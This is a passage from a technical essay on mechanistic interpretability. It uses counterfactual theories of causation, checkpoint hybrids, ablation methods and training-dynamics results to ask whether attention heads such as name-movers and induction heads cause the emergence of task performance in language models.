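The numbers in this example are invented. Between two checkpoints, a model's logit difference on IOI rises from 0.2 to 3.2. Name-movers form during that interval, and other parts of the model, including the S-inhibition heads, also change. A researcher builds two hybrid models from the saved weights and tests all four combinations.

| Name-mover heads | Rest of the model | Logit difference |
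|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.2 |
| New | Old | 0.7 |
| Old | New | 0.4 |
| New | New | 3.2 |

Moving only the new heads into the old model raises performance by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Replacing only those heads in the new model with their old versions lowers it by 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. Since the total rise is 3.0, the heads seem to account for 17% of it by the first calculation and 93% by the second.

The answers differ because the parts work together: the new name-movers are of little use without the new S-inhibition heads. The size of this interaction is the difference between the two answers:

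interaction = (3.2 − 0.4) − (0.7 − 0.2) = 2.3

More than three quarters of the rise therefore comes from neither part alone. For the rest of the model, the same calculations give 0.2 for adding it to the old heads and 2.5 for removing it from the new ones. The shares add up to 177% if each part is credited with the drop its removal causes, but only 23% if each is credited with the gain from adding it to the old model. Averaging the two figures for each part makes the total 100%, with 1.65 for the heads and 1.35 for the rest, but no experiment could show that this is the correct way to divide the credit.

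The removal figure matters for the formation claim because the claim is about what would have happened if the heads had stayed the same while everything else changed. The claim is true of the name-movers here, since most of the rise disappears without them. It is also true of the rest of the model, so other parts can be responsible too. The low figure of 0.5 shows only that the new heads were not sufficient by themselves.

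Putting back the old heads tests this claim better than ablating the new ones, since ablation also removes whatever those heads did before they became name-movers. But a hybrid model combines parts from different checkpoints, and Barez and colleagues note that a model may represent the same information differently at different checkpoints. The new heads might fail in the old model because it encodes the signal they read in another form, even if every part they need is present.

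A successful transplant would also need careful interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention can succeed by bypassing the computation that the unmodified model uses. If the new heads had raised the old model's logit difference to 3.0, this would have shown that they can produce the performance in that model, but not that the performance arose this way during training.

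### When a substitute head is waiting

Suppose the researcher returns to the first checkpoint, blocks the name-movers from forming and continues training. A different head, which never specialised in the original run, learns to copy names, and by the second checkpoint the logit difference is 3.1. The necessity claim is false, since performance emerged without the original heads. The formation claim is still true, because the substitute head did nothing in the original run, and a model that combines the name-movers' weights from the first checkpoint with all other weights from the second still scores 0.4.

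Philosophers call this preemption, a standard problem for theories that explain causation by what would have happened without the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of these theories to David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that, roughly, an event causally depends on a distinct event if the first would not have occurred without the second. In a standard example of preemption, assassin A shoots a dictator, and assassin B, who was ready to shoot, holds back on seeing A pull the trigger. A's shot clearly killed the dictator, even though he would have died without it.

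Training could easily produce such cases, because it changes the weights in directions that reduce the loss. Once one group of heads copies names well, a second group that does the same can reduce the loss only a little further, so training pushes other heads less strongly towards copying names. The heads that form first may therefore prevent the substitute from forming.

Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. Training has a similar chain. Removing the name-movers 100 steps before the second checkpoint would probably leave too little time for a substitute to form, so performance at that checkpoint would suffer. Performance therefore depends on the name-movers being in place at that late stage, which depends on their having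 formed.

This works only if the substitute is slow. If a model already has backup name-movers, performance may never depend on the regular heads. Lewis's chains also fail in a well-known example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight.

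Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and separately Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, proposed a different test, in which we change the suspected cause while holding everything outside the process under study as it actually was. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was the cause.

The case of the heads needs three variables, each equal to 1 if the thing in question happens and 0 otherwise. N stands for the formation of the name-movers, S for that of the substitute, and P for good performance at the second checkpoint:

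N = 1
S = 1 − N
P = the larger of N and S

In the actual run, N = 1, S = 0 and P = 1. If we set N to 0 and follow the equations, S becomes 1 and P stays at 1, so the necessity claim is false. If we set N to 0 but keep S at its actual value of 0, P becomes 0, so the name-movers count as an actual cause of the performance, which is the formation claim. An experimenter can create this second situation in a neural network, though the equivalent, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, may seem strange to imagine. The hybrid that scored 0.4 was such a case, because it contained the substitute head as it was in the original run.

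The formation claim is harder to apply when performance is overdetermined. Suppose two groups of name-movers form, and the new model's logit difference is 3.2 with both groups, 3.0 with either one alone, and 0.4 with neither. Restoring the old version of one group lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so neither group satisfies the formation claim as the table states it. Yet adding one group to a model with neither raises the logit difference by 2.6. A researcher who only removed one group at a time would conclude that no head mattered much.

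Lewis set such cases aside because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock weakened the test to also allow holding other variables at values they did not actually have. If the second group is kept in its old state, the first makes a large difference and counts as a cause. For research on heads, it is probably simpler to make the claim about both groups together, because restoring the old versions of both removes 2.8 of the 3.0.

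Chance further complicates the necessity claim. Suppose performance emerges in all of ten ordinary training runs continued from a checkpoint, but in only three of ten when the heads are blocked. The heads are then not strictly necessary. But they meet Lewis's condition for such cases, which is that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause.

Barez and colleagues describe a forked-run experiment that would produce such figures: several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. They also cite Frankle and colleagues' finding that continuations from early in training can reach quite different solutions even if they differ only in the random noise of training, while later ones tend to reach similar solutions. Because heads form early, comparing a single blocked run with a single ordinary run would be weak evidence.

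### Bringing performance forward without making it possible

A substitute might also form, but more slowly. If performance appears at 5 billion tokens in the original run and at 9 billion when the name-movers are blocked, the name-movers made it appear 4 billion tokens earlier, even though it would have emerged without them.

In an example of the opposite kind, from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thought that common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay, but not of the fire. By the same reasoning, the name-movers are a cause of the early arrival of performance but not of its existence. Under Lewis's later theory, from 2000, one event causes another if changes to the first would alter whether, when or how the second happens, so the rain does help to cause the fire. Critics take this result as a reason to reject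 the theory.

The necessity claim would be true if the event were defined more narrowly. If "the emergence of performance" means its emergence at 5 billion tokens, it would not have happened without the name-movers. Lewis rejected such narrow definitions as a general policy. If the exact time and manner of a death are essential to it, then eating dinner before taking poison becomes a cause of the death, because a full stomach slows the poison. A claim that heads are necessary must therefore specify by what point in training. In this example, the name-movers are necessary for performance to emerge by 6 billion tokens, but not by 300 billion, the length of a full Pythia run.

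### What an intervention may change

In Woodward's theory, one variable is causally relevant to another if intervening on the first can change the second, provided the intervention does not affect the second by any other route. For heads, this exclusion condition means that the intervention must affect performance only through the heads under study. Lowering the learning rate of a whole layer, for instance, would delay a name-mover head in that layer, but it would also slow the layer's MLP and its other heads. If performance then emerged late, any of these could be the cause.

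Recent papers argue that interpretability research often leaves such conditions unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the task measure reflects the property of interest. Backup heads directly violate the second assumption. According to Lin and Liu, measures such as faithfulness capture what changed after an intervention, but a causal claim also needs a reason why that change identifies one particular mechanism.

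Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues, and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person did the coding, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the logical point doesn't depend on it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the three levels of Pearl's "causal ladder". From lowest to highest, these cover associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher one. The match in timing between heads and performance is at the lowest level. Hybrid models provide evidence at the middle level, and the necessity claim is at the highest because it is about one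 particular training run.

According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching shows that changing some components is sufficient to change behaviour on average, but not that those components are necessary or that they are the only ones that could do this. Anyone who claims that a component is necessary has to specify what they hold fixed, because the result can depend on it. Without the name-movers, the logit difference is 0.4 if the substitute head is held fixed and 3.1 if it isn't.

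They also consider claims at the highest level largely unverifiable in practice. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks, at least in part. An experimenter can give a model the same sentence with and without certain heads, or restart training from a saved checkpoint with the same data in the same order, whereas a doctor can't see how the same patient would have done both with and without treatment. It is harder to decide which of the possible comparisons "responsible" refers to.

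### Whether heads can cause a performance they are part of

One could also object to calling the heads a cause of performance at all. When a model completes the IOI sentence, the name-movers' copying is part of what the model does. Lewis required a cause and its effect to be distinct events that do not overlap, so saying "hello" does not cause saying "hello" loudly. If the heads' activity is part of the performance, it seems that it cannot cause the performance.

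Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, discuss this problem for biological mechanisms. They use the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, and constitutive explanations, which describe the parts that make up a process. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The firing of a certain sensory neuron is part of that response. The worm's evolution and development are earlier causes of its ability to respond this way.

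The implementation claim is constitutive (about how the trained network performs the task), and the other three are etiological (about how it came to do so). Much of interpretability addresses constitutive questions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by "model-level" explanation, which explains a network's output probabilities in terms of the network itself. Such an explanation could be complete without covering how training produced the network.

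Craver and colleagues accept that parts do not cause the wholes they belong to, but reply that a part can still lie causally between the input and the output of the process. The touch causes the neuron to fire, and the firing causes the backward movement. Likewise, the sentence causes a name-mover head to attend to "Mary", and the head's output raises the logit of "Mary". The head causes the answer, which comes after the head's activity and does not contain it, without causing the whole process from sentence to answer.

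To establish that a part has this position, they propose combining three experiments: inhibiting the part to see whether the output changes, stimulating it to see whether the output occurs, and supplying the input to check that the part becomes active. The part's activity also has to match across the experiments. For example, extreme stimulation can kill the worm's sensory neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so researchers can't learn about the normal response by killing the neuron. A researcher could run the three experiments on a name-mover head by ablating it, forcing it to attend to "Mary", and recording where it attends on ordinary sentences. The name-movers in GPT-2 small put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, so forcing the weight to 1.0 might not meet the matching condition.

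Philosophers still disagree about how experiments can identify the parts of a mechanism. Craver's original 2007 theory relied on mutual manipulability, which means that changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe the theory as making constitution a relation between wholes and their parts that is different from causation. But one cannot intervene on a whole without also changing some of its parts, which violates Woodward's condition. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, agrees that this makes mutual manipulability impossible. The reply about inputs and outputs avoids the problem because it requires interventions only on the input and the part.

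For emergence, the reply needs another step, because the suspected cause is the formation of the heads during training. If "performance" means the logit differences that a researcher measures at a later checkpoint, the formation of the heads is a separate, earlier event that can cause those differences. If it means the ability itself, the answer is less clear. When the name-movers are the last part of the circuit to form, their formation completes the ability, so it is odd to say that it causes the ability to appear a moment later.

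This also affects the argument from timing. If performance depended on certain heads from the time it first appeared, those heads could not have formed after it. The finding that they formed "at the same time or just before" therefore partly follows from the claim that they implement the task, so it supports a causal claim less than an independent observation would.

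## Other explanations that fit the same timing

Suppose the heads develop and performance improves in the same short stretch of training, and this coincidence isn't an artifact of the measures or the circuit search. At least six explanations fit that timing besides the claim that the heads caused the improvement and determined when it happened. Most of them don't affect the implementation claim, but they threaten the other three claims in different ways.

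### A wider change inside the model

Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may be learning to compose layers in general during the window. Composition means that a later layer reads what an earlier layer has written, as an induction head does with the output of a previous-token head. If so, induction heads would become possible at the same moment as many other mechanisms that need two layers, and some of those might also use earlier text to predict later text.

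Suppose the in-context learning score rises by 0.3 nats, with induction heads contributing 0.1 and other two-layer mechanisms 0.2 (invented numbers). The prefix-matching score would detect only the induction heads, so the curves would look just as they do now, and a researcher would credit the induction heads with the entire rise.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation and induction heads equally well. A one-layer model has no induction heads and no large rise in in-context learning, but it can't have any other two-layer mechanism either. In the Pythia models, successor heads appear at about the same time as induction heads, although incrementing a number doesn't require finding an earlier copy of it. However, most of the changes in the Harry Potter passage occur where words repeat, as one would expect if induction were the main cause.

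The suggestion is also a little vague. "Learning to compose layers" could just be a name for several heads changing at once, in which case it isn't a separate cause. It could be a common cause only if the heads depend on a shared component that forms before them. A previous-token head is a plausible candidate, because many later heads can use its output once it exists.

If the explanation is right, the formation claim is false for most of the rise, because 0.2 of the 0.3 nats would still have appeared if the induction heads had stayed the same while everything else changed as it did. The necessity and timing claims would fail for the same reason. The implementation claim would be only partly true, so ablating induction heads at checkpoints within the window is a fair test. Unknown mechanisms could explain less of the performance on IOI, because name-mover and copy-suppression heads account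 for most of the heads' direct effect on the logit difference in the Pythia models where Tigges and colleagues measured it. A shared earlier part could still have allowed the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads to form together.

### Shared data and training settings

The common cause could also lie outside the model, in the training data or in settings such as the learning rate. Two arrangements are possible:

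data and settings → heads → performance

data and settings → heads, and separately data and settings → something else → performance

In the upper arrangement, the data affect task performance through the heads, and all four claims can be true. In the lower one, the heads are a side effect. Both arrangements produce the same curves, so evidence that the data determine when the heads form is not by itself evidence against the heads causing task performance. It does change how strongly the agreement between models supports that causal claim.

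Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far the settings fix the date. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (how many sequences go into one weight update) from 4 to 512 and the context size C (how many tokens each sequence has) from 4 to 2,048. The date of emergence is the point where the best prefix-matching score in the model first bends upward. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 in all and fitted one formula to them:

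updates before induction heads emerge = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

When updates are converted to tokens, the predicted and observed dates have a correlation of 0.986. Adding model size to the formula doesn't improve the fit.

Every Pythia model has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the formula gives the same point in training for all of them, about 390 updates or 0.8 billion tokens. (Tigges and colleagues give a later point, soon after 2 billion tokens, probably because the formula marks where the curve starts to rise.) The models also train on the same data in the same order. If these shared factors determine the timing, it will be the same in Pythia models of every size, whether or not the heads cause the performance.

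Several training runs per model size would help a little. *Pythia* considered this but decided against it because 25 random seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars. New seeds alone might not reveal much, since the timing hardly changed when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three seeds each. Changing the training data would be more useful. The Pythia suite already includes a second copy of each model, trained on data with near-duplicate documents removed, and researchers could check whether the timing of the heads and of task performance shifts together between the copies.

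The learning rate also affects both heads and MLPs. It usually climbs from near zero to its maximum during a warm-up at the start of training. If Pythia's warm-up takes 1% of training, as in Aoyama and colleagues' own models, it ends at step 1,430, or 3.0 billion tokens, which is within the window of 2 to 8 billion tokens in which name-movers appear. All parts of a model learn faster when the learning rate is high, so heads and MLPs could both improve quickly around then without either causing the other's improvement. The published configuration files would show the actual warm-up length, and training a model with a different one would be a stronger test of this explanation.

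The maximum learning rate also varies, from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.00012 for the two largest. Those two learn IOI later than the middle-sized models, possibly because of their lower learning rate rather than their size.

Training data can affect whether induction heads form, as well as when. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it the second time. Induction heads form if 10% of tokens complete a recurrence and the follower repeats 90% of the time. They don't form if 90% complete a recurrence and the follower repeats only 10% of the time, although the number of repeated pairs is the same. So these heads form when copying the follower is usually a good prediction. Any other mechanism that exploits repetition would learn from the same kind of text, so it could improve task performance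 at the same time as the heads form.

For natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the score climb more steeply but did not change when it began to climb. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a large effect on the date in an artificial task. Their model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to produce its value. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head. The time until the model reaches 5% accuracy follows

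time ∝ (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary made the ability take 1.7 times as long to appear, and doubling the number of pairs made it take 4.8 times as long. Repeating the queried key within the list made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and showing certain keys more often across the training data made it appear up to twice as soon.

The two papers seem to disagree about long contexts, which make induction heads form earlier in the formula above but later in the key-value task. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer stretches of natural text provide more tokens and more repeated pairs per update, whereas a longer list of pairs mainly makes the right one harder to find. In both cases, the data strongly influence when the heads form, so the heads and task performance could emerge at the same time because of the data alone.

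### Another component that finishes last

In the hypothetical case where S-inhibition heads form after the name-movers, task performance emerges when the last part of the circuit forms. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of this in a model with two attention layers followed by an MLP.

The model receives four labelled items and has to label a fifth. There are three labelling schemes, and an item's label can differ between them, so the model must infer from the examples which scheme applies. The fifth item is not among the examples, so the model can't simply copy its label. Accuracy rises in three jumps.

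| Accuracy | What layer 1 does | What layer 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the item in question | Attends to the item in question |
| About 75% | Attends to the labels of the examples | Attends to the item in question |
| 100% | Joins each example item to its label | Attends to the joined examples |

At 75% accuracy, the model uses the labels but ignores which item each belongs to. The last jump needs two changes, one in each layer, and the attention scores for both rise as accuracy jumps. Someone who measured the heads in only one layer would see them form during the jump and might conclude that they produced it. They would be right that those heads were needed, but they couldn't tell from the curves which layer's change had delayed the jump.

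Zucchet and colleagues saw something similar in the key-value task. It requires two attention layers, yet there is only one jump, and both layers learn their patterns at the same time. The researchers think this may be why the number of pairs matters so much, since each layer would add to the delay, but they haven't tested this.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained versions with several heads per layer. Accuracy rose smoothly in these versions because different heads specialised in different parts of the task in parallel, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. Several parts can therefore be completed without a visible jump in performance, and one of them may still have finished last.

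In models trained on natural text, the evidence for a missing part is weaker. Aoyama and colleagues tested how often their models correctly continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which is almost exactly what induction heads are defined as doing. This accuracy always rises after the prefix-matching score, by a delay that depends on the settings. The time at which accuracy rises scales with batch size to the power −0.59, while the time at which the heads form scales with batch size to the power −0.37. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 1,024 thus shrinks the ratio of the first time to the second by a factor of 64^0.22, or about 2.5. If accuracy followed the heads after a proportional delay, the two powers would be equal.

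One possible reason is that another component, such as whatever turns the heads' output into the highest logit, develops on its own schedule. The use of accuracy as the measure could also be responsible. Accuracy counts only the cases where the right token ranks first, while the average rank of the right token improves at about the same time as the heads do. The power for average rank is −0.52, but its confidence interval overlaps the one for the heads.

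As in the invented case, the timing claim is then false for the heads under study. The formation claim is also false if those heads had already stopped changing. For Greater-Than, the last part to form could be one of the late MLPs, which the timing comparison did not include.

### Partial success that strengthens the heads

The heads may form because the model already does the task slightly better than chance, although the curves can naturally be read as showing heads that form and then improve performance. Training strengthens a head only if that lowers the loss, which depends on what the rest of the model can already do with the head's output. For example, copying "Mary" to the final position does not lower the loss if nothing there turns the copy into a higher logit for "Mary".

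Zucchet and colleagues work this out in a model simple enough to analyse with equations. Its input is a list of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model has to learn that transformation, and it has to learn to attend to the last vector instead of spreading its attention evenly. Let w measure how far it has learned the transformation, and let Δ be the attention score of the last vector minus that of any other. Both start at zero. Near the start of training, for large T and d, they change approximately as follows:

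rate of change of w = k(1 + Δ)

rate of change of Δ = k × w

where k = 1/(T√d)

At first, w grows at rate k, while Δ doesn't grow because its rate is proportional to w. Attending to the right vector doesn't help until the model does something useful with it. After a short time t, w is roughly kt and Δ is roughly (kt)²/2, so when w reaches 0.1, Δ is only 0.005. From then on, each makes the other grow faster. The loss hardly changes for a long time, roughly proportional to T√d, and then drops sharply.

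So the attention pattern is partly an effect of the model's first progress on the task, but it is also the main cause of the later rise. If attention stayed evenly spread, the model could still learn the transformation perfectly, but it would apply it to the average of all T vectors, and the error would fall by only a fraction 1/T, or 0.2% with 512 vectors. The formation claim is therefore true in this model. The timing claim is also true, because if attention were on the right vector from the start, w would approach its final value over a time of about d instead of T√d. With d = 64 and T = 512, that is about 64 units of time instead of about 4,000.

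The attention pattern and the rest of the model influence each other during training. The timing of the pattern depends on how fast the rest of the model learns. If one vector is repeated often in the training data, the model learns what to do with it sooner. This draws attention to the right position, which then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. A researcher who looked only at attention and loss would miss that the process began with learning the repeated vector.

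The premise that heads emerge "at the same time or just before" performance doesn't have to hold exactly. With this kind of feedback, performance can start to rise slightly before the heads form, and that wouldn't be evidence against the heads causing performance to emerge. It would be evidence against this if a large part of the rise had already happened before the heads formed.

The simplified model learns to attend to one fixed position, whereas where a real head attends depends on the content of the text. Zucchet and colleagues found similar plateaus and sharp drops in ordinary small transformers, but they showed only in the simplified model that the transformation develops before attention. It is unknown whether name-movers form this way.

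### A competing mechanism that fades

Performance can also jump when no head changes, because something that was interfering goes away. The clearest example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, becomes able to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in small transformers that learn modular addition, where the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. With p = 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37.

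The general method these networks learn converts addition into rotation around a circle. For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(ω(a + b − c)) at several frequencies ω. When c is correct, all the cosines equal 1. When c is wrong, they differ between frequencies and partly cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues knew the general method the network learns, so they could measure its strength separately from accuracy. They divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The general method strengthens gradually during circuit formation, and the network removes the memorising components during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, places the jump in performance in the cleanup phase. Until then, noise from the memorised solution masks the general one.

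Here is an example of this with invented numbers, for a problem the network has not been trained on. Each component adds to the logits, and the network answers correctly if the right answer has the highest total.

| Stage | General circuit favours the right answer by | Memorising parts favour a wrong answer by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 | 8 | Wrong by 8 |
| Circuit formation complete | 5 | 8 | Wrong by 3 |
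| Cleanup complete | 5 | 2 | Right by 3 |

The answer changes from wrong to right between the last two rows, even though the circuit stays the same. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses a similar method. It assumes that only two families of circuits matter for the loss, one that memorises and one that generalises, and measures each by the logit it gives the correct answer.

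The general circuit implements the ability in the last row, and without it the network would have only memorised answers. But forming the circuit earlier would have made the jump in performance happen earlier only if it also made the cleanup happen earlier. The claim that forming the circuit caused the improvement therefore holds when comparing the checkpoints in the first and last rows, but not those in the last two.

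In networks that grok, the correct circuit forms long before performance jumps, so early formation does not rule a circuit out. It is doubtful how far this applies to Pythia. Networks that grok see a small set of examples repeatedly, while the standard Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens from a collection of 334 billion and so never finish a single pass. They are very unlikely to have memorised the answers to IOI sentences, but another mechanism could compete with the circuit. A tendency to predict the most recent name would favour "John", the wrong answer in the standard IOI sentence, and the name-mover heads might not raise performance until that tendency weakened.

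Using logit difference as the measure for IOI partly guards against this problem. In the table, the margin between the right and wrong answers rises from −8 to −3 as the circuit forms, even though the answers stay wrong. Logit difference is the same kind of margin, so it should rise as the circuit grows, even before the competitor disappears, as long as the contributions roughly add up. A sudden rise in logit difference with no change in the heads would suggest that a competitor had been removed.

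### Mechanisms that share parts

Memorising and generalising circuits compete. Mechanisms can also help each other form, which makes it hard to say which ability the heads belong to. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that two strategies in the same small transformer both competed and helped each other form.

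Singh and colleagues' model has two attention layers and no MLPs. It sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that it has to label. One of the examples always shows the same character as the third image, and each character keeps its label throughout training. The model can therefore find the matching example and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it can store each character's label in its weights and pick that label out of the two shown. To tell these strategies apart, they swap the labels of the two examples. A model that copies then gives the swapped label, and a model that relies on stored labels gives the original one.

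Copying appears first. The two strategies coexist from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and stored knowledge then takes over completely.

Both strategies use the same layer 2 heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output, but they differ in layer 1. While the layer 1 heads attend to the previous token, the model copies from the matching example. As they come to attend to their own position, the model switches to stored knowledge. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. Putting the final layer 2 into earlier checkpoints hardly changed the model's behaviour after the initial plateau. Fixing layer 1 at a given checkpoint kept the behaviour as it was at that checkpoint.

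On the sequences with swapped labels, the layer 2 heads first attend to the label beside the matching example and later to the other label. A score based on that attention would rise and then collapse, even though the heads' own weights had barely changed in any way that mattered. Prefix matching also depends on the output of earlier heads, so a curve that seems to show when one head formed may instead show when another changed.

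More surprisingly, the strategies also cooperate. When Singh and colleagues randomized the labels in each sequence so that only copying could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the layer 2 and output weights from a finished ordinary run and held them fixed. Copying thus emerged more easily when the model could also solve the task from stored knowledge, because learning to do so helped form a part that copying needs.

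That finished run had gone through a copying phase, which might have shaped its layer 2. A repeat of the test therefore used weights from a run whose data allowed the model to use only stored knowledge. Copying still emerged, but only with weights from between about 10 and 32 million sequences, presumably because layer 2 was not yet developed before then and had become too specialised afterwards.

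The strategies also compete, mainly for layer 1. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the run with only stored knowledge and continued training on the ordinary data. Copying appeared for a while when they started from an early checkpoint, but never when they started from a late one. They reproduce the whole pattern with a small mathematical model in which copying needs parts a, b and c, stored knowledge needs parts b, c and d, and a penalty discourages having a and d together. The model also correctly predicted that copying would persist if it were eventually as accurate as stored knowledge, which happened when the matching example was an image identical to the one to label.

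For the four claims, the trouble lies in treating one ability in isolation. The layer 2 heads implement copying while copying lasts, and copying would not have emerged without them. But training on another strategy helped to produce them, and blocking them would damage both strategies, so a fall in one would be hard to interpret. Delaying them could prevent copying altogether, if stored knowledge had time to establish itself by another route. (A model with a single layer can learn the stored-knowledge strategy, so other routes exist.)

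Tasks often share components in language models too. The IOI circuit uses induction heads to signal a repeated name, but these heads help predict repeated phrases of every kind, and sentences like the IOI ones are probably too rare to have produced them. The same may be true of name-mover heads, since copying a name is useful in any text that mentions a person twice. If so, the IOI ability appears when heads that formed for other reasons happen to perform the task in combination.

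### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using the curves alone, but they can by blocking the heads during training, delaying their formation, or giving the model working heads early. The predictions below assume that the intervention affects performance only through these heads and that no other heads take over their role.

Blocking the heads can't show whether they determine when performance emerges or whether the timing depends on another component, because performance fails in both cases. Giving the model the heads early distinguishes the two. A common cause inside the model and one in the data lead to the same predictions for the heads, so separating those explanations also requires changing the data or the training schedule. If partial success at the task strengthens the heads, all three interventions give nearly the same results as they would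 if the heads influenced performance but not the reverse. One could test for this feedback by freezing the rest of the model at an early checkpoint, training only the heads, and checking whether they still form.

| Explanation | Heads blocked | Heads delayed | Heads formed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads cause the rise and set its date | Performance stays near chance | Performance comes later by about as much | Performance comes earlier by about as much |
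| A wider change in the model enables both | Most of the rise still happens, at the usual time | Most of the rise happens at the usual time | Most of the rise comes no earlier |
| Data or schedule affects both separately | Most of the rise still happens, at the usual time | Most of the rise happens at the usual time | Most of the rise comes no earlier |
| Another component finishes last | Performance stays near chance | No change until the heads become the last part to form, then later | Performance comes no earlier |
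| Partial success strengthens the heads | A very small rise, then a standstill | Performance comes later | Performance comes earlier, and the rest of the model learns faster |
| A competing mechanism fades | Performance stays poor even after the competitor has faded | No change unless the heads form after the competitor has faded | No earlier, unless the heads help to displace the competitor |
| Mechanisms share the heads | This ability and others that use the heads fail or come late | Performance comes later, or never if a rival strategy takes over first | Performance comes earlier, if the other parts can use the heads in that form |

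## Removing heads from finished checkpoints and moving parts between them

Most of the interventions in the table above require retraining a model. Disabling some heads in a saved checkpoint and measuring performance on the task takes far less compute. This tests only the implementation claim, but repeating it at many checkpoints also shows when performance began to depend on the heads. For example, if other two-layer mechanisms produced most of the rise in in-context learning, ablating the induction heads during the rise should remove only a small part of the improvement up to that point.

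### What each kind of ablation holds fixed

To ablate a head, a researcher must choose what replaces its output and which later parts of the model the change can affect.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays as it was in the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the head's output to zero | Only components that do not read the head's output |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the head's output with its average over some reference texts | The same, plus whatever the head writes on all the reference texts alike |
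| Pattern-preserving ablation | Sets the head's output to zero and forces every head to reuse its attention weights from the normal run | Where every head attends |
| Attention knockout | Stops a head from attending to chosen positions | The head's ability to read from all other positions |

Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation for their main results. They ran the model once to record the attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and one head's output set to zero. In a model without MLPs, this makes a head's contribution easy to interpret. Apart from layer normalisation's rescaling, the logits are then a sum of terms from the heads and one term that depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning has to come from the heads.

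But this method misses heads that work by directing other heads' attention. A previous-token head matters to an induction head mainly because it determines where the induction head attends. If the attention weights are frozen, the induction head still attends to the right token after the previous-token head is removed. A researcher would conclude that the previous-token head hardly matters, although the induction head could not work without it. Freezing the weights would also hide the importance of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which, according to Wang and colleagues, write into the queries of the name-mover heads.

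Şahin and colleagues wanted to know which heads copy the right token at the end of a repeated random sequence, so they replaced each head's output at the last position only with its average over 10,000 texts. Ablating at every position would also have disrupted the previous-token heads, which act earlier in the sequence, and these would have looked like induction heads.

The result of mean ablation also depends on which texts are used to compute the average. If they are few-shot prompts, the ablated head still outputs whatever it outputs on all such prompts, which might include the information that the text is a list of examples. Averaging over ordinary sentences removes that shared output too, so the same head can seem more important.

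### Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in their small models, at checkpoints throughout training. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning comes from induction heads, from the time it starts to rise until the end of training. This is good evidence that a wider change in these models did not produce most of the rise. Other two-layer mechanisms would also have to write their results through heads, so removing those heads would have lowered the in-context learning score.

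Removing most other heads raised the score, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Damage to the model can therefore increase it. Suppose the two losses are 4.0 and 3.6, for a score of 0.4, and removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction raises them to 4.3 and 3.7. The model is now worse at both positions, but the score has risen to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because some tokens can be predicted either in the ordinary way or from the context, so the context partly compensates when ordinary prediction fails.

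They therefore also used a second measure, which compares predictions token by token. Take the loss on each of 10,000 tokens at the end of the window, subtract the loss at the start, and scale the resulting list of numbers to length 1. Call this list d. Then, for any head:

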